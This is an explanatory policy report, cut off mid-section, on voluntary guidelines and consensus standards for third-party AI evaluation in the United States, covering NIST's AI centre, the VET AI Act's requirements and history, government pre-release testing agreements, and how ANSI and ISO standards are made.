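# Voluntary guidelines and consensus standards for third-party AI evaluation in the United States

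## Who checks AI systems in the United States, and against what

In third-party AI evaluation, someone independent of the companies that build and run an AI system tests the system or examines the company behind it. Few laws in the United States require companies to undergo such evaluation. Evaluators work mostly from documents that companies do not have to follow. Some are guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement laboratory. Others are standards agreed on by committees of firms and experts, or specifications that companies and evaluators write for themselves.

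Buyers, insurers and state attorneys general may all want someone other than the developer to check an AI system, but they have different questions, and one test report would probably not answer them all. Suppose a company announces that its model for drafting doctors' replies to patients is safe to release. A hospital group thinking of buying it wants to know whether the drafts are sound for its own patients, many of whom write in Spanish. The hospital group's insurer wants to know how often a bad draft will lead to a lawsuit, and what that will cost. The state attorney general, who can sue companies over deceptive advertising, wants to know what grounds the company had for calling the model safe. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over the error rates it had advertised for software that summarises hospital patients'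 records.

### Evaluation, assurance, audit and standard

An *evaluation* is a measurement of what a system does. Here an evaluator might give the model two thousand old patient messages, have physicians grade the drafts, and report the share that contain a dangerous error. NIST groups such work under TEVV, which stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. A model can meet its specification and still be useless to the hospital if the hospital needs it to handle Spanish and the specification doesn't include that.

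*Assurance* means checking a claim about a system, or about the organisation behind it, and producing a report that other people can rely on. An *audit* is a formal kind of assurance in which the auditor compares evidence with written requirements, known as audit criteria, and reports whether the evidence meets them. An auditor may not test the model at all, and may instead check whether the company ran the tests required by its own policy and whether anyone with the power to delay the release read the results. A company with flawless records can still have a poor model, so a buyer such as a hospital would be unwise to accept an audit of the company in place of an evaluation of the product.

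A *standard* is a written set of requirements or methods meant for repeated use. NIST's *technical guidelines* are looser advice on method, with no legal force of their own. A *voluntary consensus standard* comes from a body with open and balanced procedures, a right of appeal and general agreement among participants. An *industry specification* may look similar, but a company, a consortium or a group of evaluators wrote it without the full procedure. The choice of document matters because an auditor can't check whether a system is "safe" without a specific criterion, such as "no more than one dangerous draft in ten thousand, as graded by two physicians." Someone still has to choose that number, which is not a technical decision.

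Checks are also classified by who does them. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own product, as when an AI company publishes its own test scores alongside a new model. In a second-party check, the customer or someone acting for the customer examines it. NIST says its AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation at the point of purchase for USAi, the government's platform for AI tools. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both developer and customer. METR, a research nonprofit in California, acts as a third party when it tests how much a developer's new model can do without human help.

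Assurance is *external* only if the checker is independent of both the developer, who builds, trains or owns the system, and the deployer, who operates it. The hospital would be the deployer, so even a careful trial of the model by its own staff would be internal assurance, and the insurer and the attorney general might reasonably discount it.

### NIST and its AI centre

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and does not license, inspect or fine anyone. Its unit most concerned with advanced AI has been renamed twice in three years.

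The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and to provide places to test them. On 3 June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with the regulation and "censorship" of the previous administration. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order left existing legal definitions alone, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, and some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's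 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

NIST's AI centre has changed its name more often than its work. The list of tasks on its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the list of June 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI". The centre is to write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and sign voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators. It leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. These tests focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, which are far removed from problems such as bad medical advice in Spanish. The centre also assesses foreign models and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that it considers burdensome.

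The centre is also small for so long a list of tasks. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it money.

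The same report goes too far in saying that the centre has stopped publishing its research, which had prompted questions from Congress in August. NIST's list of the centre's news includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and a draft guideline on measuring how much AI increases what people can do, open for comment until 22 February 2027. But the centre could keep publishing advice to evaluators without publishing its findings on American models, which are more useful to a buyer.

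### Standards bodies, evaluators, auditors and lawmakers

*Standards bodies* run the committees that write consensus standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission share a committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, not how well a particular model performs. The American National Standards Institute represents the United States in ISO and accredits the American organisations that develop standards. NIST takes part in such committees and has begun writing early drafts for them.

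*Evaluation organisations* do the testing. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) named METR, RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University and the company Scale AI among the centre's partners, who can give it access to their unpublished benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Scale later released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). An evaluator can be more independent of one developer than of another. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so Scale is not fully a third party when it tests Meta's models, though it can be when it tests another developer's.

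*Accounting firms* have little experience testing models, but they have long issued opinions that third parties rely on. They already examine companies' data-security controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and auditing an AI company's procedures would be similar work. It is much less clear whether they can judge the model itself. *Developers* such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run most of the tests, and they usually decide what outsiders may see.

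States have attorneys general and, increasingly, their own AI statutes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against such laws, but lawyers writing for JD Supra explain that an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. Congress could override state laws or impose a federal duty to test, but it has done neither. One proposal before it, a Senate bill called the VET AI Act, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for AI assurance. Another, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

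### Why the federal approach has been voluntary

Part of the explanation is that Congress gave the work to a measurement agency. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 it told NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, and in January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which remains the main American reference on the subject. It has four functions:

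- Govern: decide who in the organisation answers for AI risk, and under what policies.
- Map: work out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test and track the risks that the mapping turned up.
- Manage: rank those risks, act on them, and decide whether to go ahead at all.

For the company with the medical model, mapping should identify the patients who write in Spanish, measuring should produce an error rate for them, and managing would mean fixing the problem or restricting the product to English. The framework contains no pass mark. Under Measure, NIST recommends regular assessment by people who did not build the system, who can be independent assessors or the company's own experts from another team. A company can therefore follow the framework in good faith without ever using an outside assessor.

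The rest of the explanation is political. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems" (White House, 2023). It also required developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general models with possible military or criminal uses, to submit reports to the government, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Later that month he signed another order, which made American "global AI dominance" the policy and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

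America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, makes more than 90 recommendations, and NIST counts over 25 that name the agency. Federal support for AI evaluation largely continued after the change of government. The plan recommends supporting the science of evaluating models, writing guidelines for federal agencies that want to test their own systems, and revising the Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST still listed the revised framework as future work in March 2026.

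The two administrations differ less on compulsion than their language suggests. Biden's order required reports, but his officials, like Trump's, relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing. The subject matter has changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, meaning systems that behave in line with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Trump's officials also treat voluntary cooperation as a matter of principle. When the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

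### Government testing under agreements with developers

The federal government tests AI models, sometimes before their release, but this is not the outside check that the hospital wants. Under the first agreements, dated 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI would give the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. These agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

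On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would block. The agreements also cover work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST reports that under the centre's memoranda, developers waive their terms of service so that it can attack the models' defences, and it shares the results confidentially.

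Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, opened a second channel. In it, President Trump told security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly rules out reading this as authority for compulsory licensing. The names of the participating companies are not public. The NSA's deputy director did not give them when he discussed the programme in August, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

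The voluntary approach has limits, though. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The government can evidently compel developers to act when it is alarmed, without a standing rule that they could read in advance.

Government testers have more access than private evaluators do, and can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that a private evaluator could see only with a security clearance. But the Congressional Research Service observes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for a public account of the testing and did not include every leading developer. The newer scheme could also miss models if large developers decline to join or 30 days prove too short. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the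 NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. She proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have the advantage of taking no money from developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the industry than of the government.

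In a private third-party evaluation, a developer, a buyer or a charity pays for the work, and the parties agree on what the evaluator may examine. The report can go to whoever needs it, if the contract allows. The evaluator has less access and may worry about not being hired again, but only this kind of report is likely to reach the hospital and its insurer. Even if they could read a confidential finding that the model would not help someone make chemical weapons, it would not settle their questions.

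As of December 2026, people who check AI systems in the United States have many voluntary documents to choose from, but very little law to apply. Besides the Risk Management Framework and the ISO standards, NIST has issued texts on automated testing, the statistics of test results and monitoring after release, some of them still drafts. One state, Illinois, passed a law in July requiring the largest frontier developers to undergo outside audits from 2028. No federal law requires an audit. The White House accord of September is a set of promises, and according to ABC News, the administration had not explained by early November how they would be monitored. A hospital buying an AI system can write any of the voluntary texts into its purchase contract, but it will have to pick one, and the developer may already have tested its model against another.

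## What the VET AI Act would have NIST write

The Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Act, or VET AI Act, is a Senate bill that would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, so that buyers and developers can work from a common text. The guidelines would cover both companies' checks of their own systems and checks by outsiders. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the current version, S. 2615, on 31 July 2025. Congress has not passed it.

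The bill places duties only on NIST, the Secretary of Commerce and a new advisory committee, so companies that build or use AI could ignore the guidelines without penalty. Because the bill provides no money, NIST would have to pay for the work from its existing budget unless Congress separately gave it more.

### Internal and external assurance

The *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines external assurance as "an independent and impartial evaluation" of an AI system by a "nonaffiliated third party", meaning a qualified evaluator with no ownership, financial or staffing ties to the developer or deployer. The evaluator must follow either NIST's new guidelines or "consensus-driven voluntary standards".

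Internal assurance is an organisation's evaluation of itself. The bill requires this to be "independent" too, meaning that the reporting structure has to encourage impartial evaluation and prevent conflicts of interest. An evaluation would probably not qualify if the engineers who built the medical model graded its drafts and their product manager decided which results to pass on. It might qualify if a separate team did the grading and reported to the board. Unlike an outside evaluator, that team would not have to follow any guideline or standard.

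Both kinds of assurance are meant to verify claims about how the system works and how the developer tested it, including whether it is fit for its intended use. They are also meant to find significant errors or inconsistencies in the testing, the risk management or the company's internal governance, and any substantial vulnerability in the system. For the medical model, an evaluator might check the developer's claim that 98% of drafts contain no dangerous error, or discover that nobody had tested the model on messages in Spanish.

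The bill joins the two purposes with "or", so an evaluator could honestly verify the 98% figure, look for nothing else, and still have provided external assurance as the bill defines it. A hospital that receives such a report should ask which purpose the evaluator was hired for.

The purposes differ only in that external assurance also covers "any negative societal impact". The bill doesn't define the phrase, but it would presumably include a model that widened the gap in care between English and Spanish speakers across a whole state, even if no single hospital noticed. When Hickenlooper and Capito first introduced the bill in 2024, internal assurance covered societal impact too, but the Senate Commerce Committee removed it that year without a written explanation. A developer is badly placed to judge its own effect on society and has little reason to report a bad one, which is an argument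 for the change. However, the developer often has the usage data that would reveal the problem first.

These definitions are broad. The bill defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. It sets no threshold for size, cost or computing power, so the guidelines would have to work for a spam filter as well as the largest models. Anyone who trains a system counts as a developer, so a hospital that trained the medical model further on its own patients' letters could well be one.

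### What the guidelines would have to contain

The bill sets ten requirements for the contents. The first two concern subject matter. NIST would have to identify consensus standards on five subjects and then supply methods and best practices for the same five:

- safeguards for consumers' privacy
- ways to assess and reduce harm to individuals
- the quality of datasets
- documentation and disclosure to outside parties, including where content came from
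- governance and process controls.

Cyberattacks and biological weapons, a major focus of NIST's AI centre, are not on this list. NIST could perhaps include them as harms to individuals, but it would not have to. The list also includes harm to individuals but not societal impact, so an outside evaluator may have a mandate to look for negative effects on society but no guidance on how to do so. This mismatch looks like a drafting oversight.

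NIST would also have to set common definitions for the methods of testing, evaluating, verifying and validating a system. This may be among the most useful of the ten items. If one evaluator counts a draft as dangerous when it could delay treatment, and another only when it could cause death, the hospital can't compare their error rates.

Two further requirements concern how often and how widely to assess a system. If the developer updates its model every month, an outside report from January may be of little use to the hospital by June, but a full reassessment every month would cost too much. The guidelines would recommend how to decide which updates require reassessment, based on the system's risks and its use. They would do the same for the scope of the assessment, including the minimum information or technical resources that the evaluator should receive. For the medical model, this could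 mean access to the exact version on sale and a record of the developer's own tests. An evaluator negotiating for such access could at least cite a federal document.

However, the recommendations are for "a developer or deployer to determine" how often examinations happen and what they cover, so the company being examined would still make those decisions.

Disclosing the results would also be voluntary. NIST would give guidance on how a company "may disclose, as appropriate" what the evaluator found, how it might correct the faults, and how to document the corrections. A developer that received a bad report could keep it private. To see the report, the hospital would have to make disclosure a condition of purchase, which is probably feasible for a large hospital group but not for a small clinic.

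The Act would also require NIST to recommend ways of protecting confidential information. An evaluator testing the medical model, for example, might see patients' messages and trade secrets. Without such protection, a developer would have a legitimate reason to refuse access, so the provision may help evaluators as much as developers.

The remaining three requirements limit what NIST can write. It must align the guidelines with voluntary consensus standards, including international ones, and incorporate those standards and industry best practices, in each case "to the fullest extent possible". It may not prescribe any specific solution, product or service. NIST could therefore advise testing a medical model on messages that resemble those of the hospital's own patients, but could not favour one company over its competitors by requiring its testing software. The people who write consensus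 standards would gain influence, because NIST would have to adopt as much of their work as it could.

In their summary of the bill, the sponsors promise specifications for "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The term does not appear in the bill itself. NIST could include the practice among its testing methods, but the bill does not explicitly require it.

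### Public comment, the committee and the study

NIST would have to seek public comment on at least one draft, for at least 30 days, and post every complete draft on its website. It would also hold workshops and other public meetings as its director saw fit, consulting industry, universities, consumer advocates and trade unions, among others. Thirty days is a short time for a small patients' group to respond to a technical document, though NIST could allow longer.

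After NIST published the guidelines, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint an advisory committee of up to 20 people. It would need at least one representative from each of twelve groups, including developers, deployers, evaluators, civil rights organisations and professional accreditation bodies. The committee would study how other fields license or certify the people who verify compliance, then recommend what qualifications and independence an AI assessor should have and whether some combination of existing accreditation schemes would be enough.

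The secretary would also begin a study of the assurance sector's staff, tools and computing facilities, how well it protects confidential information, and the demand for its services. The study would cover whether laboratories that NIST already accredits for other kinds of testing could test AI systems.

If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the deadlines would fall as follows.

| Step | Limit in the bill | Latest date |
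|---|---|---|
| NIST publishes the guidelines | 1 year after enactment | 1 March 2028 |
| The committee and the study begin | 90 days after publication | 30 May 2028 |
| The committee and the secretary report | 1 year after each begins | 30 May 2029 |
| NIST completes its first review of the guidelines | 2 years after publication | 1 March 2030 |
| The committee ends | 1 year after its report | 30 May 2030 |

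Everything after the first row runs from the day of publication, so if NIST published the guidelines late, the rest would slip too. NIST might well be late, because a year is not long to write sound advice on assessing every kind of AI system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes the assessment of AI systems as an open technical and policy problem. Despite years of work by academics, companies and governments, it is still hard to build a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to measure, and there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

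The steps also come in a strange order, because NIST would publish its advice to evaluators up to fifteen months before anyone reported on whether enough competent evaluators existed to follow it. The committee's recommendations on what an auditor should know would only be for the secretary "to consider", and they could come after the first auditors in Illinois had started work, since the audit duty there begins in 2028.

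### Who decides which evaluators are qualified

The first version of the bill would have given NIST more influence over evaluators' qualifications. Sen. John Hickenlooper's office announced in early July 2024 that the bill would lead to recommendations for "the certification of third-party evaluators". The text that followed on 24 July, S. 4769, was already milder. The copy of the *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, has eleven content requirements instead of ten. The extra one required NIST to recommend the qualifications, expertise, professional licensing and accountability that assessors should have. The definition of a nonaffiliated third party relied on those recommendations, because evaluators had to be qualified "as determined by" the guidelines.

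Because of that cross-reference, an evaluator that did not meet NIST's voluntary recommendations would not have qualified as a nonaffiliated third party, however independent it was, and its work could not have counted as external assurance.

The Senate Commerce Committee removed both the requirement and the cross-reference before it reported the bill in December 2024, as the marked-up text of U.S. Congress' *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) shows. The 2025 bill keeps the committee's wording. An evaluator would need "demonstrated expertise" in relevant fields, including data privacy and security and the management of AI risks, as well as familiarity with the type of system being evaluated. The bill assigns no one to decide whether an evaluator has demonstrated that expertise. It gives the question of qualifications to the advisory committee, which would report long after the guidelines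 appear.

The change is defensible because NIST writes measurement methods and has little experience of deciding who may practise a profession, and because an early list of qualifications might have favoured large accounting firms over small research groups that are better at testing models. But it would make choosing an evaluator harder for buyers. Under the 2025 version, a hospital would have to judge an evaluator's expertise itself instead of asking whether the evaluator met NIST's criteria, as the 2024 version would have allowed. A hospital that could judge that expertise reliably would have less need of an outside evaluator.

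The committee made some smaller changes in 2024 that probably improved the bill. The amended bill would require NIST to review the guidelines at least every two years instead of "periodically". NIST would also have to publish them as a separate document, whereas the original let it include them in a new edition of the AI Risk Management Framework. The advisory committee would have 20 seats instead of 15, with a new place for nonprofit associations of assurance professionals.

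### External assurance before there are guidelines

The bill's definition of external assurance depends on NIST guidelines or consensus standards that may not exist yet. Suppose the hospital hires an independent laboratory to test the medical model the day after Congress enacts the bill, and the laboratory follows its own careful protocol. The test would not count as external assurance under the bill, because NIST's guidelines would be up to a year away and the laboratory's protocol is not a consensus standard.

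Because internal assurance requires no particular method, the developer's own audit team could meet the definition on the first day, while the outsider doing more rigorous work could not.

An evaluator could instead use an existing consensus standard, most obviously ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor who examined the developer against it might argue that the result was external assurance, since an assessor may look for errors in "internal governance". But the definition also calls for an evaluation of an AI system, and an audit of management may not be one. If the argument succeeded, the hospital would have external assurance from the audit of the developer but not from the test of the product.

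The bill never defines "consensus-driven voluntary standards", so a generous reader might stretch the phrase to cover a specification that several evaluators had agreed on among themselves. That reading would include the laboratory's work, but it would blur the line between a consensus standard and an industry specification. The bill seems to rely on that line elsewhere, when it mentions consensus standards and industry best practices separately.

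The gap matters little on its own, because no right or penalty in the bill depends on whether an evaluation counts as external assurance. The hospital could read the laboratory's report and act on it whatever its legal name. The gap would cause trouble if a state law or purchase contract used the bill's definition. A contract signed in April 2027 that required "external artificial intelligence assurance" under the VET AI Act might be impossible to fulfil for a year if the product had no suitable consensus standard. Congress could fix this by accepting a published, documented method until the guidelines came out.

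The gap was wider in the original bill. The guidelines were also to determine who was a qualified evaluator, so arguably nobody could have been a nonaffiliated third party until NIST published them. The committee removed that dependence on the guidelines, which at least allowed evaluators to qualify before publication.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

The sponsors mainly argue that the public has to rely too much on AI companies' own claims. In a July 2024 release headed *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*, Sen. John Hickenlooper's office argued that companies make claims about their training, red-teaming and risk management "without any external verification". The bill would create a path for independent evaluators to serve a function like that of evaluators in finance. Hickenlooper had set out the idea that February in a speech on his "Trust, but Verify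 Framework".

The complaint is still largely fair. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. "Entirely" is too strong, because the government has tested some models, but the results are mostly confidential. The bill might not fix the problem, because a developer could still choose its evaluator. The comparison with finance is also weaker than it looks, because public companies in the United States have to submit audited accounts, while the bill would not require AI developers to submit anything.

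Capito likes that the guidelines would be voluntary. When the senators reintroduced the bill in 2025, she called it "a commonsense bill" whose guidelines would only help the systems that chose to adopt them, according to *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*, from her office. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted a more impatient Hickenlooper: "The horse is already out of the barn when it comes to AI."

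The bill had a wide mix of supporters in 2024, including the technology trade group CCIA, the contractor Booz Allen, the Institute of Internal Auditors (which had supplied some of the bill's language) and several AI safety advocacy groups. CCIA's counsel praised voluntary standards as a form of "flexible regulation", while the policy director of OTI called the bill a necessary step towards a meaningful regulatory environment. A voluntary bill can please both those who hope it will lead to binding rules and those who hope it will make them unnecessary. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy predicted that the bill "would solve" outsiders' inability to tell whether a company's evaluation was complete and honest. That was too optimistic, because a guideline does not give outsiders any access.

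The most consequential opponent was Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024), he considered the committee's AI bills, including the VET AI Act, regulatory overreach and would therefore oppose them unless their sponsors amended them before a full Senate vote. On the day the committee approved the bills, he proposed amending one of them to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, but lost 14 to 12 along party lines. Communications Daily (2024) reports that Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's chair, replied that the order was not in any of the legislation before them.

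It is hard to describe the VET AI Act as "overreach". AGORA classifies the 2024 bill as applying primarily to the government, and *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, approves of it because it "wisely does not mandate AI auditing". R Street does worry about auditing rules that might pressure developers to censor speech. A better version of Cruz's objection is that voluntary guidelines may not stay voluntary once lawmakers and large buyers have a federal text to cite.

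In *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* (2024), Brandie Nonnecke welcomed the bill before its text was public, but thought it would work only if it addressed AI's "socio-technical" challenges, which arise from how people and institutions use a system. By that measure, removing societal impact from internal assurance was a step backwards.

### Where the bill stands

The 2024 bill, S. 4769, got further than its successor. The Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July 2024, a week after its introduction, and Cantwell reported it to the Senate on 18 December, according to CongressDocket's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act*. That put it on the Senate's calendar with about two weeks of the 118th Congress left. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended, as all unenacted bills do. AGORA lists it as "defunct".

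S. 2615 had to start over. It was referred to the same committee, which Cruz has chaired since January 2025, and LegiScan's *US SB2615* records no action after the referral. The bill may have gained some support since then, as PolicyRisk's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, as cosponsors from 26 February 2026. The Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2026) shows that Young introduced a separate bill on AI standards and evaluation tools, S. 3952, on the same day, with Hickenlooper and Cantwell among its cosponsors.

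Some members of Congress have meanwhile moved towards stronger measures. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, backed a discussion draft, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), under which licensed "independent verification organizations" would audit the developers of the most powerful models. The draft focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and probably wouldn't cover the maker of a modest medical model. In October, Cantwell released principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

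The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and S. 2615 will lapse then unless it becomes law first. A member of Congress would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the committee's 2024 approval would not carry over. The earlier bill took almost five months just to get from the committee's vote to the Senate's calendar, so 1 March 2027 is an optimistic date for enactment. Each month of delay after that would push every deadline in the table back by a month.

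## What makes a standard a consensus standard, and how one is made

The VET AI Act relies on "consensus-driven voluntary standards" without defining them. Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions to federal agencies on using standards, already defines something very similar. OMB (2016) announced the current version on 27 January 2016.

Under OMB's *Circular No. A-119*, a voluntary consensus standard is one that a standards body has developed or adopted through a process with five attributes:

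- Openness: interested parties can take part without discrimination, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has a meaningful part in the work, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows enough time to review drafts and resolves conflicting views impartially.
- Appeals: the body has an impartial way of handling complaints about procedure.
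- Consensus: participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after a fair hearing of objections.

These five attributes concern how a standard is made, not how good it is. A committee could meet all five and still produce a poor test for medical models, and an excellent protocol written by a single laboratory would not qualify as a consensus standard. Appeals are also limited to procedure. A patients' group could appeal because the committee did not notify it of a meeting, but not because the committee allowed too high an error rate.

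The Circular excludes professional rules of personal conduct and "institutional codes of ethics" from its definition of a standard. An AI company's published principles therefore probably would not count as a standard, no matter how many other companies signed them.

### The duty on federal agencies

The definition matters because the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of "government-unique" ones, which the government writes for its own use. The requirement does not apply when a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical". The policy is meant to save the government the cost of writing its own standards and to draw on private expertise.

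Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, wants to buy a model that drafts replies to patients. If a suitable consensus standard for testing such models existed, the department would have to use it in the purchase or send OMB a report, through NIST, explaining why it had used a government-unique standard instead. A private hospital group or a state government would have no such duty.

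The agency itself judges what is impractical, which weakens the duty. "Impractical" covers a standard that would not meet the agency's needs or would be less useful than another. The agency also keeps its authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. For instance, a committee could set how physicians should grade the drafts and leave the department to decide whether one dangerous draft in ten thousand is too many. That seems sensible, since the committee's members know more about measurement than about how much risk veterans should have to accept.

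For now, the department would probably find no consensus standard that fits. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, repeats the agency's earlier finding that relatively few of the main international AI committee's projects have focused on measurement. None addressed the effects of deployed AI systems on society. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB lets agencies use other standards or write their own. A federal contract could therefore include a laboratory's protocol that no committee has approved.

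### How NIST makes a guideline

NIST staff write a guideline, publish it as an "initial public draft", collect written comments and revise it. They then publish either a final text or another draft. The comment period is usually a month or two. For *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), it ran for 60 days, from 7 August to 6 October. NIST (2026) allowed 39 days for comments on a draft report about attacks against AI systems, which it issued on 9 November.

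NIST first asked for views on the AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and published it 18 months later, after two full drafts.

Nobody outside NIST votes on its guidelines. NIST decides which comments to accept, and commenters have no appeal comparable to the one a consensus body must offer. This makes the process quicker and perhaps the text more coherent, but it also means public comment alone does not make a guideline a consensus standard.

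NIST can also act as a consensus body. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) describes how its information technology laboratory seeks consensus by "canvass", or polling a list of interested organisations on a draft. The laboratory has long used such procedures for the format in which police forces exchange fingerprints, and could in principle use them for an AI guideline.

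### How a committee makes a standard

To make an American National Standard, a developer accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) announces a project, recruits a committee from the affected groups, circulates drafts, and holds a ballot and a public review. The developer must try to resolve objections before ANSI will approve the standard. The process commonly takes more than a year. *Z136 Consensus Process*, the Laser Institute of America's guide to how it makes laser safety standards, quotes ANSI's definition of consensus as agreement by more than a simple majority, but not necessarily by everyone.

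ANSI enforces its procedural rules, at least formally. ANSI (2026) gave accredited developers until 9 March to confirm that they complied with its current rules, and warned that those who did not reply might lose their accreditation.

Much of the consensus work on AI takes place internationally, in ISO's joint committee on AI, SC 42. Its voting members are national standards bodies. INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, represents the United States. An American company that dislikes a draft must therefore persuade INCITS/AI to oppose it, and even then the United States has only one vote.

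The stages below combine ISO's guide to voting with a chart in Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course for committee members.

| Stage | What happens | Usual voting time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies decide whether to start, and at least five must offer experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | No ballot |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment and try to agree; they may skip this stage | 8 weeks |
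| Draft international standard | National bodies vote, after eight weeks for translation | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | National bodies vote again, if the committee needs this stage | 8 weeks |

According to an older ISO planning guide, a draft passes each of the last two stages only if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 40 countries voted for or against a draft, eleven votes against would block it.

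According to Standards Norway, developing a standard takes up to 36 months on the default path and as little as nine on the shortest. Voting and translation alone take 40 weeks on the default path, even without a final draft, so a committee can finish in nine months only by skipping stages, and it would need a nearly finished text at the start.

### How an industry specification changes

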